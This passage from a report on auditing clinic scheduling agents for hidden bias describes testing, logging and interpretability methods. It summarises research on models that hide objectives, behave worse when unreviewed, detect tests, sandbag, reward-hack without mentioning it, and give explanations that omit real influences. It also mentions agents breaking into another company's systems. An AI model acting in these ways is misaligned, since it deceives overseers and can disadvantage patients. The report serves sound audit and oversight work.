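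The test measured the waits the site offered. Actual waits may differ, because patients can phone, take a cancellation or go elsewhere. The listings covered only about an eighth of the relevant specialists in Berlin, and practices that join a paid booking site may be unusual. The researchers also left out listings with slots for only one type of insurance, so the study doesn't measure the disadvantage of finding no slot at all. It also doesn't show why practices treated the two groups differently. Higher fees are a likely reason, but practices may also expect the two groups to need different kinds of visit.

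Earlier German studies that tested practices by phone mostly found gaps of about one to three weeks. An American study of online booking in primary care found no difference in timing, but patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, were directed to doctors further away. A clinic that compares only appointment dates would miss this kind of rule.

### Running paired tests on a scheduling agent

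A clinic should run most tests on a copy of its booking system, so that test patients don't take real slots. It should reset the copy before each request. Otherwise the second patient in a pair may get a later date because the first took the earlier slot.

When the agent chooses between two patients, the tester must show each pair in both orders. Boresta and colleagues found that small models often picked whichever option came first. Suppose an agent picks the English speaker 80% of the time when that patient is listed first and 50% of the time when the other patient is. The average is 65%, so the effect of language is 15 points above an even split. Testing only with the English speaker first would have doubled the apparent effect to 30 points, and testing only the other order would have hidden it.

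The tester should also send some requests twice. If 4% of those pairs get different answers, a 4% difference between English speakers and C is no evidence of bias.

These tests should use whole conversations, as some of the held-out cases do, because Gibson and colleagues found that a new fact often had a larger effect when a model could see its earlier answer. In some conversations, the patient should say at the start that they need an interpreter, and in others only after the agent has suggested a date. The agent should also get voice calls, misspelled messages and requests made through a relative.

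Besides the appointment date, the tester should record results such as how many slots the agent showed, whether it offered an interpreter, how often it passed the patient to staff, and which symptoms it wrote down.

Some models can detect tests and may behave better during them, so test patients should look like real ones, with ordinary names and untidy records. The clinic should also compare the test results with its live booking log. If the agent treats C fairly in every test but patients like C keep losing out in real bookings, either the test is missing something or the live system differs from the one tested.

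### How many test requests are enough

The number of requests depends on how small a difference the clinic wants to find. For two separate groups of requests with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number in each group is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 50% of English-speaking patients and 45% of patients who need interpreters get a slot within a week, *n* is about 1,560 requests per group. Detecting a two-point difference would take almost 10,000 per group.

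True pairs can make the test much smaller, because both requests share the same illness, wait and available slots. If the two requests get different answers in only 10% of pairs, about 310 pairs are enough to detect the same five-point difference. If they differ in 44% of pairs, as with Nemotron 3 Super in Young and Matthews's gender test, the clinic needs about 1,400 pairs. The cases also need to vary, because sending one case 1,600 times shows only how the agent handles that case.

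Real bookings accumulate more slowly than test bookings. Detecting a 65–35 split between tied patients takes about 85 decisions, but detecting a 55–45 split takes about 780. A clinic with 100 such decisions a year would need almost eight years to detect the smaller split, so smaller clinics should combine their logs or rely more on test patients.

An outside auditor can do much of this without seeing inside the model. For *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho trained 1,650 small classifiers and measured how well an auditor could estimate the difference between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries, and more computing power to analyse them, generally reduced the error much more than access to the classifier's inner layers did. The classifiers were simple, with five inputs, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a scheduling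 agent.

In a second experiment from the same paper, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the classifier's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance at spotting the switch. A clinic therefore shouldn't rely on a test if the supplier runs it and picks which version of the agent to test. The auditor should choose the cases and confirm that the tested version is the one patients use.

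### What to log and who should see it

An auditor can't reconstruct the agent's choice from the final booking alone. The clinic needs to save the facts as they stood when the agent chose, because categories and waiting times change later.

| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Everyone considered for the slot, with the reason for each exclusion | Whether a group drops out before the ranking |
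| Each patient's category, days waited and score at that moment | Whether the agent followed the declared rule |
| Version of the model, instructions, scoring code and settings | Whether a pattern began with an update |
| Time, language, channel and deadline of each offer, and the reply | Whether patients had a real chance to accept |
| Every override or change of category or status, with the person and the reason | Whether staff or software changed the order |

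The agent's explanation of its choice is worth keeping, but it can't replace these records. The software that carries out the agent's function calls should write the log, and the agent should have no permission to edit it.

The clinic also needs to know patients' language, ethnicity, disability and neighbourhood to compare groups. It can store these details separately from the data the agent uses and link the two only for an audit, subject to applicable privacy rules. Deleting these details would make many hidden rules impossible to find.

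Booking managers should routinely see overtakings and overrides. An auditor who reports to neither them nor the supplier should have the full log with names removed. Patients should be able to see the entries about their own offers. The public should get regular figures for each group, with very small groups combined so that nobody can identify a patient.

The clinic should write the outside auditor's access into the contract before it buys the agent. Otherwise, an investigation may be tightly restricted, as in a case Goyal and colleagues describe. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. They could examine only seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. A clinic investigating a possible hidden rule would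 need much more freedom.

### When to repeat the audit and when to stop the agent

The clinic should run the paired tests before launch and after every change to the model, its instructions, the scoring code or the booking software, even if the change seems unrelated. Suppliers sometimes update models without much notice, so the clinic should also run a small set of these tests every week. Managers can review overtakings monthly and fit the choice model every quarter if they have enough bookings. A yearly outside audit would be reasonable for a large clinic.

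Frequent testing produces false alarms. A weekly test at the 5% significance level will raise two or three a year even if nothing is wrong. After an alarm, the clinic should repeat the test with new cases before drawing a conclusion, unless the result suggests that patients are in danger.

The clinic should decide in advance which results will stop the agent, because managers may find reasons to continue once they depend on it. I would stop it at once if an irrelevant attribute made it miss a danger sign or respond to one late, if someone found it using an undeclared priority instruction, or if the log no longer showed which patients the agent had considered. For ordinary bookings, a reasonable rule is to stop if a repeated paired test finds a gap of five points or more and the confidence interval excludes zero. A smaller gap should lead to an investigation and a deadline for fixing it. The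 five-point threshold is a judgement, and a clinic should set a lower one for P1 and P2 patients.

The clinic should keep filling slots after it stops the agent. It can rank patients with the published rule in ordinary code and have staff call them while someone looks for the cause. It should also go back through the log to find the patients who lost out, ask a clinician to check anyone who may have become sicker, and restore their places in line for the next slots.

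Someone must have the authority to do all this without waiting for the supplier or the next committee meeting. In 2025, PSC Support complained that changes to the liver scheme had gone unimplemented for more than five years, even though experts had agreed on them.

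## Looking for hidden priorities inside the model

Booking logs and paired tests can expose a hidden priority rule only if they include cases where the rule applies. Suppose an agent favours insured patients, but only when a slot opens at less than a day's notice and staff aren't checking its bookings. If those conditions hold for one request in 500 (an invented figure), an auditor who sends 300 random requests has a 55% chance of missing them entirely. The auditor would need about 1,500 requests for a 95% chance of meeting them even once, and a single odd answer among that many would look like ordinary inconsistency.

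A model can also behave differently when there are signs that nobody is checking. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five small models to misbehave only when their instructions said that nobody reviewed their replies. In that condition, one of them stopped warning users about obvious dangers. The researchers tried ten ways of provoking the hidden behaviours, such as writing the first words of the model's answer for it, but the five models showed these behaviours no more often than five normal ones.

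A clinic could create such a condition by accident. It might test an agent such as Amazon's while staff complete the bookings, then later let the agent book alone. The agent's instructions may then change much as they did in this experiment, so the clinic should test both modes. An auditor with enough access can also look for the rule inside the model.

### The 2025 audit of a concealed objective

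In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether people could find an objective that a model was hiding. They trained a language model to seek high scores from the automated grader used in training, even where the grader's preferences were mistaken, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model knowing nothing about the objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026).

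The three successful teams had access to the training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model. The successful teams' methods included searching the data, trying unusual prompts and using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each ideally representing one idea.

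The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. For a clinic, the data may be easier to get than the weights. If a supplier trained an agent on past bookings, an auditor who reads those bookings might find a bias towards insured patients without examining the model.

Four teams is also a small sample. But in another exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, sending messages to models wasn't enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

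### Which tools helped in AuditBench

Human auditors are hard to recruit, and they can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator. They built 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. The four versions combined two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit it.

Some behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary conversation. Others were narrower, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. One model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. This behaviour is the closest to a hidden priority rule in a clinic, because the model favoured one group of people.

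The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | The model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User messages with a helper | The model writes what a user might say | 53.2% |
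| Prefilling with a helper | The tool writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Automated test summaries | The investigator reads reports from Petri, a testing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the model's internal activity towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the same three prompting tools did no better than ordinary chat. The investigator never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

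Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training in concealment. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made the investigator slightly less successful on models with stronger concealment training. For the hardest group, which had also learned from example conversations, no tool of any kind raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary chat.

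Some tools found useful evidence that the investigator then misused. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out features about competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions.

The model that favoured Anthropic's researchers was hard to catch with ordinary chat, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the helper had the model write user messages, the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to the answer in 15 of 16 runs with one version of the model and 14 of 16 with another. A clinic's auditor could have an agent write messages from imaginary patients. If those patients kept mentioning their insurance, the auditor would have good reason to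 run a paired test on insurance.

These success rates depend on a fairly weak investigator, and a stronger one might use the tools better. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a clinic given ten possible hidden rules by an auditor, nine of them wrong, would have a lot to check.

### Comparing a model with other models

If an auditor already suspects that a particular attribute matters, they can look for it directly. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) describes a method for finding the neurons that respond to racial and ethnic cues, then changing their activity to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The second step is important because a model may represent a patient's ethnicity without using it to choose between patients.

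When the auditor doesn't know what to look for, a comparison with other models can help. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, do this in five steps:

1. Run the same text through several reference models and record their internal activity.
2. Train one shared dictionary of features that can approximately reconstruct the activity of all these models, and work out what the features mean.
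3. Run the text through the new model and fit a simple translation from the shared features to its activity.
4. Subtract the reconstruction from the new model's real activity, and train a second dictionary on what is left.
5. Find the leftover features that are most active in suspicious answers, then suppress them to see whether the behaviour stops.

The leftover part is *r* = *h* − *Dz*, where *h* is the new model's activity, *z* is the list of shared features and *D* is the translation. Anything the reference models have in common should mostly end up in *Dz*, so a behaviour unique to the new model should stand out in *r*.

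Wu and Che tested this on versions of Mistral and Qwen with 7 billion parameters. They trained each model to promote a fictional dessert brand, to defend the ancient theory that planets move on epicycles, or to advocate worship of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best matching feature from an ordinary sparse autoencoder ranked 12th, and the best from a method that compares two models ranked 9th. Suppressing the leftover features cut the planted behaviour from 100% of relevant answers to zero, but it could make answers generic.

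The planted objectives were obvious, and the researchers compared answers that showed them with answers that didn't. An auditor looking for a bias towards insured patients might not know which bookings to compare. The method also misses any bias that the reference models share. If they all rate women's symptoms as less urgent, that bias will look normal in the audit.

### Testing how easily a model learns a behaviour

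Kane and colleagues' method, limited-parameter finetuning, relies on the idea that a model needs less training to show a behaviour it already has. The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Write a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour.
2. Train a copy of the model on them, but let only a small, random share of its trainable parameters change.
3. Test the copy on new prompts at regular intervals to see how strongly it shows the behaviour.
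4. Divide its final score by the score of a copy in which all the trainable parameters could change.
5. Repeat the process with a similar model or a different behaviour for comparison.

The ratio in step 4 is *R* = *e*ₚ/*e*₁, where *e*ₚ is the score when a share *p* of the parameters can change and *e*₁ is the score when all of them can. A value near 1 means that training only that share was almost as effective as full training. If *p* is too small, no model learns anything, and if it's too large, every model learns the behaviour and the difference between them disappears. Useful values of *p* were usually between 3% and 25%.

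With 5% of parameters free to change, the method distinguished all five models that misbehaved when unreviewed from their normal counterparts. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on, using examples related to the hidden behaviours but not exactly matching them.

Kane and colleagues also tried it on a behaviour nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. At 5%, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had provoked in the model.

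To check a clinic's agent, an auditor could write examples in which the agent picks insured patients over equally urgent ones who have waited longer. If the agent learned this preference from the examples much faster than the model it was built on, the auditor should investigate. But the method can find only behaviours the auditor thinks to test, and it doesn't reveal when they appear. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often it gives false alarms or misses a real behaviour.

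Both methods need more access than most clinics have. A clinic that rents a model over the internet normally can't see its internal activity or choose which parameters to train. The supplier would have to run these checks or let an independent auditor do so.

### What an agent's stated reasons are worth

A clinic can read an agent's explanations much more easily than its internal activity. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations mention the facts that change a decision. The researchers used a language model to read sample applications for jobs, loans and university places and suggest facts that might affect decisions. They then made pairs of applications that differed in one such fact and gave them to seven models. They counted a fact as an unmentioned influence if it shifted decisions significantly and the models cited it in at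 most 30% of the answers where the decision changed.

On at least one task, each of the seven models was influenced by factors it didn't mention. Most of these influences favoured women or minority applicants, typically by 2 to 6 percentage points. Three models approved loans 2 to 5 points more often when the applicant seemed proficient in English, and two of the three also favoured formal writing. Similar preferences in a scheduling agent could hurt C even if its explanations mentioned only urgency and waiting time.

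Claude Sonnet 4 gave opposite answers to two loan applications that differed only in one sentence about religion. It never cited religion as a reason. It called the same level of debt a serious problem in one answer and acceptable in the other, so someone who read only one of the explanations would probably have found it reasonable.

The seven models are now old, but newer ones have shown similar behaviour in medicine. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tested three models, including GPT-5.4-mini, and found that they rated the urgency of identical symptoms differently depending on the patient's socio-economic status. The effect tended to protect poorer patients, apparently because the models assumed that they had less access to care. The models mostly left this out of their reasoning, and telling them to avoid the bias didn't remove it.

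Training can make explanations less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score) became 61% less frequent. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that the direct pressure caused the drop.

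If the signs of shortcuts are proportional to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 the model took at the start, it took 126 by the end. The number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, so the number it did mention fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was taking fewer shortcuts.

The same mistake could happen at a clinic. Suppose a reviewer sees an agent write that it passed over C because of two missed visits, and the supplier retrains the agent to avoid such statements. The agent might stop mentioning the visits but still count them against C. The supplier should instead train the agent on the choice itself and use paired tests to check that C's missed visits no longer affect that choice.

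Stated reasons are still worth reading. If an agent writes that it chose patient A because A was insured, the auditor has a strong lead, but should still test whether insurance affected the choice. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds only to call them irrelevant. An explanation that doesn't mention insurance is weak evidence that insurance had no influence.

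### A planted-rule exercise for a clinic

Before a clinic trusts its auditors to find a hidden rule, it could plant one and see whether they find it. This exercise is a proposal, not a completed study. In the closest precedent among the work above, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour certain loan applicants. Their method found 34 of 40 such biases and always identified whom they favoured.

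The clinic's declared rule could rank patients by urgency and then by time waited. The planted rule could put an insured patient ahead of an uninsured one in the same urgency category if their waits differ by less than three weeks. If A is insured and C isn't, A would get Thursday's slot, although C has waited 15 days longer. Someone outside the audit teams would prepare several kinds of agent.

| Version | How it favours insured patients | How auditors might find it |
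|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Its instructions tell it to | Read the instructions |
| Trained rule | It learned to from examples | Run paired tests on insurance |
| Conditional rule | It does so only when staff don't review bookings | Test both modes, or use limited-parameter finetuning |
| Indirect rule | It records their symptoms more fully, and ordinary code does the ranking | Compare its summaries with the original messages |
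| Clean copy | It has no planted rule | Nothing to find |

The organiser should first confirm that each planted rule changes bookings, since it would be unfair to fault auditors for missing a rule that has no effect. The organiser should also test the clean copies, because an agent may respond to insurance status before anyone plants a rule. In Aljohani and colleagues' triage tests, adding a patient's insurance status sometimes changed a model's rating.

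The auditors shouldn't know what the rule is or how many copies have one. One team could get only the booking log, a second could also send test patients, a third could also read the instructions and settings, and a fourth could also inspect the model and its training data. If each team has the same amount of time and may name at most three suspected rules per copy, the clinic can see what the extra access adds. A team should get full credit only if it identifies both the favoured group and the conditions under which the rule applies.

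False alarms matter as much as successes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team finds the rule in 90% of the planted copies but also reports one in 30% of the clean copies. If one real agent in 20 had such a rule, only about 14% of the team's reports would be correct. The exercise also needs many copies, because a team that finds the rule in eight of ten planted copies could have a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

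As with paired tests, the clinic should use a copy of its booking system. It should also delete the altered agents afterwards so that none is used with real patients.

A good result would still not prove that the auditors could find every hidden rule. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to detect than those that emerge on their own. Auditors who have heard about the exercise may also look for insurance first, so the clinic should plant a different rule each time.
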